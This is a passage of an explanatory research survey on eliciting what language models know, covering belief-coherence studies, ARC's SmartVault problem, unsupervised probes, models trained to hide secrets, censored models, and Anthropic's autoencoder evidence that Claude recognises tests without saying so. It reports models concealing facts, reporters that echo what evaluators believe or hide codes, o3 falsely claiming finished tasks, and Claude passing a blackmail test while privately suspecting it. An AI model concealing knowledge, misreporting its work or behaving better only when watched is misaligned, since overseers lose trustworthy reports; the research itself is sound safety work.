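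The correction also made the forecasts less consistent with one another. If exactly one of three candidates must win and each has a forecast of 33.3%, the correction lowers each to 23%, and the total falls from 100% to 69%. GPT-5.1's uncorrected forecasts also broke such consistency rules. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts for a group of related questions together, using the original forecasts and reasoning. This cut the violations by 82% to 90% and the squared error by 9.3%.

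The Werewolf and kidney results don't rule out violations like these, because Smolin and Wilder ask many questions about one proposition per case. A model could give 16 coherent answers about whether Jamie is a werewolf, and 16 more about each other player, even if its beliefs about the players together implied five werewolves in a game with two.

### What one stated probability measures

For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary. Researchers who can ask a strong model only one question can therefore ask for a probability, but that number is a measurement whose scale still needs checking.

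One number fully describes a belief about a yes-or-no proposition, but an open question has many possible answers. *SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether a model can describe its own spread of answers in words. If a model gives the date of a battle as 1643 in six samples out of ten, 1644 in three and 1645 in one, a good description would be "probably 1643, but possibly a year or two later." The score measures how well someone who reads only the description could predict the model's answers.

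The 20 models tested generally failed to give faithful descriptions on their own, but could do so when researchers sampled several independent answers from a model and gave them back to it to summarise. The information was therefore available from the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself was a poor way to get it. The spread of a model's answers can differ from its belief about the truth. For example, a good guesser always calls heads on a coin that favours heads, while believing that it will sometimes land tails.

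### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model's answer also depends on the reasoning it happens to write. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five stated probabilities from each piece. Answers that followed the same piece were more alike than answers that followed different ones, and the choice of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case.

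They then sampled all 16 answers after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece helped predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same piece generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better. So part of the belief depends on the model and the case, and part of it forms as the model writes its reasoning.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked this process within single decisions. Their agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid drawn in text, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

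The model's beliefs about the grid changed much less than its preferred move. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its surroundings at each point, such as whether it was carrying the key. The preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with an answer switching between right and wrong.

The written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added one sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to it every time its eventual move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. This makes it hard to treat written reasoning as just a record of a belief the model already had.

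### Poor play with good information

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models often don't play games sensibly even after working out what their opponent is like. We would expect them to if they act on a belief as coherently as Smolin and Wilder suggest. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on repeated two-player games with a table of payoffs, on a version of poker, and on The Chameleon, in which players look for the one who doesn't know a secret word.

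Researchers trained probes to predict five hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five. The exception was the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

The models also became worse at learning from evidence as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another type plays it 63% of the time. Each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 63/28, or 2.25. Early in a game, the beliefs that the probes read from the activations changed by about the right amount. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

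To test whether the models used their internal information about an opponent's strategy, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move in the payoff games from the probe's estimate of that strategy. Playing that move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play captured only 34.4% of the possible gain over choosing at random, equivalent to playing the better of the two moves about 67% of the time.

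The 95% figure exaggerates how often a belief went unused. The researchers compared the best move with the model's mixture of moves, so a model that played the right move 90% of the time would still count as falling short. They report that their conclusion also holds when they use only the model's most likely move. More fundamentally, many of these games don't require a belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample game, B earns more points than A whatever the opponent does (9.6 instead of 4.2, or 7.9 instead of 4.4). Since the payoffs are random, half of all games have a move that is better in this way. A model that plays badly in those games has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent.

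The probe may also have done some of the inference itself. A simple predictor given only the payoffs and past moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, as expected, since the estimate takes little more than counting. This concern matters less than it might because the models also played worse than their own stated beliefs would have allowed.

Part of the cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the better move, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was better, it gave B a much lower probability. Swapping the order of the moves did not remove this preference, because it followed the letter. This resembles the bias towards YES in Qwen3-0.6B.

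### Walking into a wall

A more striking mismatch occurred in the grid experiment, where in three decisions the agent chose to move into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These examples come from a set of failures that Okcu and colleagues selected for study, so they show that the mismatch can happen but not how often.

For a broader measure, they define the belief–action gap as

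R = max E[value of a move] − E[value of the move taken],

where E averages over the positions that a probe considers possible. R is zero if the agent takes the best move given its decoded belief. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Meanwhile the probe's picture of the agent's position became blurrier, with the exact cell right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Better agreement between belief and action therefore did not come from a sharper belief.

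The values in this formula are also estimates. Okcu and colleagues inferred them from the agent's moves, and the estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The gap before reasoning, in particular, may reflect poor value estimates as much as the agent's failure to act on information it had.

### Capability, task and time to reason

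Smolin and Wilder gave nine models the same cases and prompts, and coherence rose with general ability, which suggests that capability matters. But Sobotka and colleagues tested two of the same models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, so their strategic games were not simply a test of weaker models.

How consistently a model acts on its stated beliefs also depends on the task. When Sobotka and colleagues repeated the payoff games with GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, acting on its stated beliefs would have improved its earnings in only 8.5% of games with two moves but 28.1% of games with three.

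The studies also differ in whether the model could reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all asked it to, while Sobotka and colleagues' main experiments required a single-letter answer. A model that commits to an answer early can contradict its own later calculation. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. When they asked in a multiple-choice question for the chance that a worker called Sam had anxiety, the model put 99.96% probability on the correct answer, 11%. When it instead continued a conversation about which condition Sam was likely to have, it named anxiety first and only then calculated the probabilities, which were higher for burnout (14.56%) than for anxiety (10.54%).

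Reasoning before answering removed most of the letter bias in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it narrowed the gap in the grid. But Sobotka and colleagues did not report the payoff comparison for those two models, so it is unclear whether reasoning would have closed the gap in earnings. Capability, task and reasoning each seem to make a difference, and measuring how much would require testing the same models on the same games with and without reasoning.

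The studies also set different standards. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a model's decisions change with its belief, while Sobotka and colleagues ask whether each decision is the best one available. A model that consistently acted only when its belief reached 40%, despite being told to act at 5%, would fully meet the first standard but fail the second.

### An answer given later

All the comparisons between a model's reports and its actions depend on asking it a question, which changes its input. Okcu and colleagues warn that their agent's reports came from a separate run of the network, and that this run may have computed facts that played no part in the original move. For example, the network may have detected the wall only when asked about it, not when the agent walked into it.

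Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tests this worry. He told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have stored a different choice in each run. Yet when he asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over the ten options, so the models made the choice when they answered.

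For comparison, he wrote a secret choice into the conversation beforehand, and the models then gave that option about 99.9% of their probability. Their answers to repeated questions changed only when no choice had been established. Other researchers had described such changes as a model's hidden belief drifting over time, but they could be a series of new choices.

The objection is strongest for choices, which have to be made at some point. A belief about a patient's kidneys can follow from the profile, which the question does not change, so the question need not create anything. The objection also does little damage to Smolin and Wilder's main result, because they predict how a model will answer and do not claim to recover a state it was in before the question. It is a more serious problem for their reasoning experiment, where they sample a probability after a piece of reasoning and the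 model may first work out that probability in its reply. It is most serious for any attempt to show that a model knew better when it acted, which requires evidence from the original run, such as the model's activations or the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

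## Training a model to report what happened to the diamond

In the experiments so far, researchers compared models' outputs with answers they already had. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to answer honestly when people can't check the answer. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, centres on the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond.

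An AI runs the vault. Its main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and outputs the footage the plan would lead to. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-rated footage. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage alone. The AI could therefore choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera.

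To predict this footage, the predictor presumably has to work out that the camera will be filming a picture. Its activations therefore differ depending on whether the diamond is there, but the predicted footage looks the same either way, just as the forecaster announced 20% on both 5% days and 35% days.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is on scenes that people understand well enough to label confidently, in the hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes they don't understand.

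### Two reporters that fit the same labels

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds what the predictor's state represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
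|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | There | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and sends the camera a perfect fake image | The diamond | No reliable label | Gone | There |

The training data contains only scenes like those in the first three rows. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss. They differ only in the last row, where the owner most needs an honest answer.

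Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and a good fake fools them in ten. The human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator that is always right matches 990. A strictly proper loss doesn't fix this, because it rewards the reporter for stating the probability it assigns to each label, and the label is what a person thinks happened.

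Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They worry that methods that work on today's AI could break down soon after AI passes human ability, with little warning. They don't argue that training would probably produce the human simulator, and a counterexample doesn't show how likely the failure is.

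### Remedies and counterexamples

One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to translate between the predictor's concepts and ours. But that translation may get more complicated as the predictor gets larger and its concepts become less like ours, while the model of human reasoning doesn't. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, the rule for identifying a diamond from them could be so complicated that the human simulator would be simpler.

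Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ways to train a model to report what happened to the diamond. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total. *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and gives a counterexample to each type.

Some proposals relied on the fact that different situations can produce identical footage. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, but a direct translator's answers can differ if the situations do. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more.

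A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the starting number from which a program generates random-looking results. Suppose people correctly believe that a certain kind of footage has a 10% chance of being fake. The direct translator outputs "gone" in the 10% of scenes where the diamond is gone. The dishonest reporter scrambles the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "gone" whenever that number is below 0.1. Its answers vary just as much, but it detects only one theft in ten.

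A stronger proposal rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. Limiting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder, but it could still hide the code in its answers to questions that people can't settle and whose answers affect little else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. When the footage is perfect, whether someone has tampered with the camera is also such a question. The Alignment Research Center thought this counterexample depended on an extra pessimistic assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals for which this was the only counterexample.

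Another approach could penalise reporters during training for reading the later stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor might work out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. The counterexample is a careful thief who fakes the camera feed first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the feed is fake, people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet settled whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell what people will believe can therefore finish before an honest one.

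One prize-winning proposal, by Sam Marks, penalises answers that change abruptly between similar scenes. In a hypothetical series of ten thefts, a screen showing the diamond goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "there". Using this difference in training requires a way to identify scenes that are nearly the same. Comparing the predictor's activations may not work, because if the predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, inserting "not" would barely change the activations but would describe a very different world.

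Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computing time was more promising, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a human simulator has to reason through the scene again. The penalty fails if simulating a person takes little enough computation, but they could not rule out a set of training scenes that would make it take much more. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

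### Answers that are true under some interpretation

Even a reporter that translates the predictor's state can go wrong. In logic, a sentence such as "the diamond is on the pedestal" is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what "diamond" and "pedestal" refer to. The training data labels sentences but not the numbers inside the predictor, so the reporter has to learn an interpretation that connects them. It may learn one that fits all the labels without using the part of the predictor that represents the diamond.

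Suppose the predictor's state includes 10,000 yes-or-no variables that are unrelated to the diamond and behave like independent coin flips. With ten labelled scenes, about ten of these variables will match every label by chance, because 10,000 / 2¹⁰ is 9.8. With 30 scenes, the chance that any of them will match every label is about one in 100,000. More data therefore rules out accidental matches, but it doesn't rule out a variable that represents whether a person will think the diamond is safe, because that variable matches every correct label that people can give.

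A flexible reporter could also make up a new interpretation for each scene. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. Making the labels true is therefore a much weaker requirement than tracking the diamond.

One possible response is to train the reporter on explanations by researchers who study what the parts of a network do. The reporter would then have to be consistent with the predictor's structure, but it would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes. The researchers also can't yet explain most of what a large network does.

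### The problem as a diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamond shapes for its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a square shows information the agent has when it decides.

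Their main example is an AI weather reporter. Sunshine influences measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The agent sees these measurements and a question, then answers. The reward can depend on the measurements, the question and the answer, but not directly on the sunshine, because the developers don't observe it. The diamond's location in the vault corresponds to the sunshine.

They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if, for every possible answer ŷ,

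P(Y = y | what the agent sees) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent sees),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An honest agent therefore gives its best guess, and it is truthful only if the guess is right. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to settle the answer.

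This definition was chosen because chatbots usually assert things instead of giving probabilities, but it allows an honest reporter to leave out a lot. If the reporter thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is gone, its honest answer is that the diamond is there. Asking for a probability and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule would avoid this, but applying the rule requires knowing what happened. The vault's owner can't check the diamond the way meteorologists check a rain gauge to score their forecasts. The reporter also has to stay honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers.

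Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator who judges the agent's answers. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the most reward simulates the evaluator. They also prove that training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

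The proof of the second result compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the evaluator will judge to be true. Both goals earn the same reward in every training situation. A training method that does not distinguish between equally successful agents may therefore produce an agent with either goal, and the two agents would behave differently only where the evaluator is wrong.

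This makes the argument from the table precise, but the title's "impossibility" overstates the theorem. Training can't guarantee an honest agent under these conditions, but it might still produce one. Real training also usually finds some solutions much more easily than others that are equally successful, and the theorem doesn't show whether this favours honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem doesn't address the problem of interpretation.

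They offer no solution, but they suggest basing feedback on a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They also suggest testing methods on models with hidden knowledge.

### Searching for truth without labels

Training a reporter without labels might keep it from imitating the people who would otherwise label its data. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

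The method turns each question into a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records a language model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. A probe then gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training the probe minimises the average of

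[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 have a loss of 1.45.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after Burns and colleagues moved the threshold so that each answer came up equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

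The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has zero loss.

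This also happens in practice. Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to film reviews, which the probe should separate into positive and negative. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly.

In another test, they inserted a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The method, which uses no labels, had found what a person believes, much as the human simulator does. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

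*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why this happens and proposes a repair. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the probe then finds the next most prominent one, which may not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods that don't use labels will also have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

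### Models that make mistakes on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the step from questions people can check to questions they can't, which the vault also requires. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In arithmetic, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 25 + 14 = 49 true. They trained one of these "quirky" models for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks, 96 in all.

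"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In the Alice prompts, the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. The best type of probe mostly followed the truth on the Bob prompts, recovering 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54%, but only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, which is how its inventors had intended it to be trained.

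They also built a detector to flag untrustworthy answers without correcting them. The detector learned how probes at every layer usually responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual their responses to a new question were. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, though some of that separation might come from the change of name.

These results are encouraging, because training could have produced a probe that predicts the model's output, and it mostly produced one that tracks the truth. But the test conditions were favourable. The base models had probably learned many of the facts before the extra training, which changed the models only slightly. The labels for Alice contained no deliberate errors for a probe to imitate, and the researchers could check all the answers.

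### A secret word

In 2025, researchers began testing models that hide a specific fact. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to play a guessing game with its own secret word. Each model gives hints about its word but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word never appears in the model's training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

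The researchers tried several ways to find the secret word. Some used only the model's text, including forcing its reply to begin with a phrase like "My secret word is". Others used its activations, through tools such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens applies the network's final word-scoring step to the activations of an earlier layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which people can interpret.

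| Method | Found the word at least once in ten attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Forced start of reply, before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Forced start of reply, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
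| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The best method was to infer the word from the hints, which are supposed to reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that actively hid a goal. The internal methods did much better than direct questions, but the logit lens scored 75% with five guesses in each of ten attempts, or up to 50 candidates.

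A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two types of secret that are harder to guess from ordinary conversation. One model follows an encoded instruction but refuses to decode it for the user. Another gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender. A separate language model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret using the output of different methods.

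The most effective methods again used only text. Writing the start of the model's reply worked well, and so did having the model write the user's next message, perhaps because it had been trained to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant. Methods that read activations also helped the auditor, but less. Newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, should also be compared with simple prompting.

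Planting a secret by training a model on a small, narrow dataset can leave unusual traces in its activations, which make internal methods look more effective than they would be on other models. In the follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues therefore mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation when training the secret-word and gender models.

### Concealment outside the laboratory

Such precautions may not be enough. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) argues that models trained to conceal information for an experiment may not represent other dishonest models well. The trained behaviour may be confined to a small part of the network, which makes it easy to detect, or it may work differently from whatever causes released models to state falsehoods.

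Researchers studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, Qwen3 models often state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the facts. The test had 90 questions and over 1,500 facts. The researchers took the facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with another model.

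Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers: dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a plain text, showing it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and training it further on honest answers about other topics. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were true, and it did this nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were similarly accurate and took less compute to run.

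In both censored models and models with planted secrets, a lot of the concealment therefore depends on the model answering as the assistant in a chat, and changing the format gets around much of it.

The most effective plain-text prompt for one Qwen3 model quotes a "censored Chinese AI" and then begins a reply from an "Unbiased AI", which the model completes. People can trust the "Unbiased AI" in this case because they can check the facts. In the vault, the same character might still say only what a well-informed person would believe about the diamond.

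Censored models are a more realistic test than models with planted secrets, but their developers still trained them to conceal information about a fairly predictable set of topics. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results may not extend to facts that a model never reveals.

Unintended concealment may be different again. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented search results the user couldn't check, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't. They did not test their methods on such cases, so it is unclear whether changing the format or asking the model to judge its own answer would also work on them.

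## Claude recognising tests without saying so

Companies test language models before release, often in simulated situations where the model has a chance to do harm. The results are less useful if the model recognises the simulation and behaves better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also looked for suspicions that Claude did not write down. These are harder to confirm than a secret word that researchers planted in a model themselves, because nobody has an independent record of what Claude suspects.

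Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. The same signs appeared in under 1% of conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Both figures come from a tool that turns activations into English, so they depend on how accurate that English is.

### Rebuilding an activation from a description

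A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation into English, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made both from copies of the model they wanted to study.

They ran the original model on a text and recorded its activation, h, at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. The verbaliser received a fixed prompt asking for a description, with h inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and wrote four or five short passages. The reconstructor read those passages, without the original text, and produced its own list of numbers, ĥ. The rebuilding error is the squared distance between the two lists:

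L = ‖h − ĥ‖².

Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to lower this error, as in ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it chooses, so training uses reinforcement learning for it, with a reward that rises as L falls.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" where each text broke off. They trained both parts on these summaries before the main training. A KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, then kept the verbaliser's style from drifting too far.

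The usual score compares the error in the rebuilt activation with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means a perfect copy. Training on the summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the rebuilding error rewards

Suppose half the activations come from French text and half from German text, and the two groups differ. If the verbaliser writes "a European language" for both, the reconstructor's best prediction is midway between the groups. If it writes "French" or "German" as appropriate, the reconstructor can predict the middle of the correct group, which lowers the error. Training therefore rewards text that distinguishes one activation from another.

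But the error would fall just as much if the verbaliser wrote "German" for the French text and "French" for the German text, because the reconstructor would learn the swap. Such a swap is unlikely because both parts start out using words in their ordinary senses, but minimising the error does not prevent it.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when the initial summaries consisted entirely of implausible statements, an autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on synthetic texts whose facts he knew exactly. In all five ordinary runs, the verbaliser developed false wording that its own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained one could make little use of.

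Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing the Claude explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The rebuilding score dropped only slightly, so the information does not depend on exact wording. This test would not detect a false statement whose meaning survives translation, such as the French and German swap.

A description can also add true information without reducing the error. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations that point left, right, up and down. A description that rules out up and down halves the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's lowest expected error stays the same and the verbaliser gets no extra reward for the description.

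Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an activation and stating what it does. A description might identify an activation as one that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", or it might state that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the identification. If so, the verbaliser can add any account of what the activation does without losing reward.

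### Counting signs of a test

For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses, leaving out tool calls, and generated an explanation for each. A language model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation did. Two of them also graded 186 explanations by hand, and 97% of their judgements matched the model's.

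| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations from consenting users | under 1% |

These percentages are all for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview seemed to suspect tests more often than it said, but gives no percentages for it.

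The two flagged Claude Code transcripts, 4% of the total, were both conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated that 4% as roughly the level of noise, and found awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. It did so in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, which checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

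The 26% is the share of transcripts flagged, not the share of the time Claude believed it was in a test. If mentions of a test occurred independently at each token, 26% of transcripts would be flagged even if only 0.6% of explanations mentioned one. Reading 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would then raise the 26% to about 70%, but would raise a figure of 1% only to about 4%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The contrast between SWE-bench and ordinary conversations is therefore more informative than either number.

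The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected awareness less often than Claude stated it outright. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and even explanations for tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

Recognising a benchmark is also different from suspecting manipulation. One of the SWE-bench explanations counted as showing awareness includes the phrase "consistent with swebench task format". The benchmark is well known, so Claude could have learned its format from training data. Recognising the format matters less for a coding score than suspecting manipulation would for a safety test.

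### Steering and more realistic tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real use, and also steered Claude's activations to try to make it more or less likely to suspect a test. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that Claude was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference at every layer raised measured awareness of testing on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. In older data from nine safety evaluations, six showed almost no awareness even without steering. Awareness could fall only on the other three, and it fell on all of them.

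They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A chemistry question that began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was not higher on the rewritten prompts for any evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

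Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but they question whether it is a belief about being tested. An activation that represented artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the rewriting in the same way.

The steering results partly answer this objection, because the added difference came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned testing. But finding mentions of testing after adding a "testing" direction may show only that the verbaliser can read that direction. The reductions are better evidence, since they suggest that the direction was already contributing to the explanations before steering. None of the checks measured whether suspicion affected Claude's actions, so they cannot show that Claude declined to blackmail Kyle because it suspected a test.

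### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

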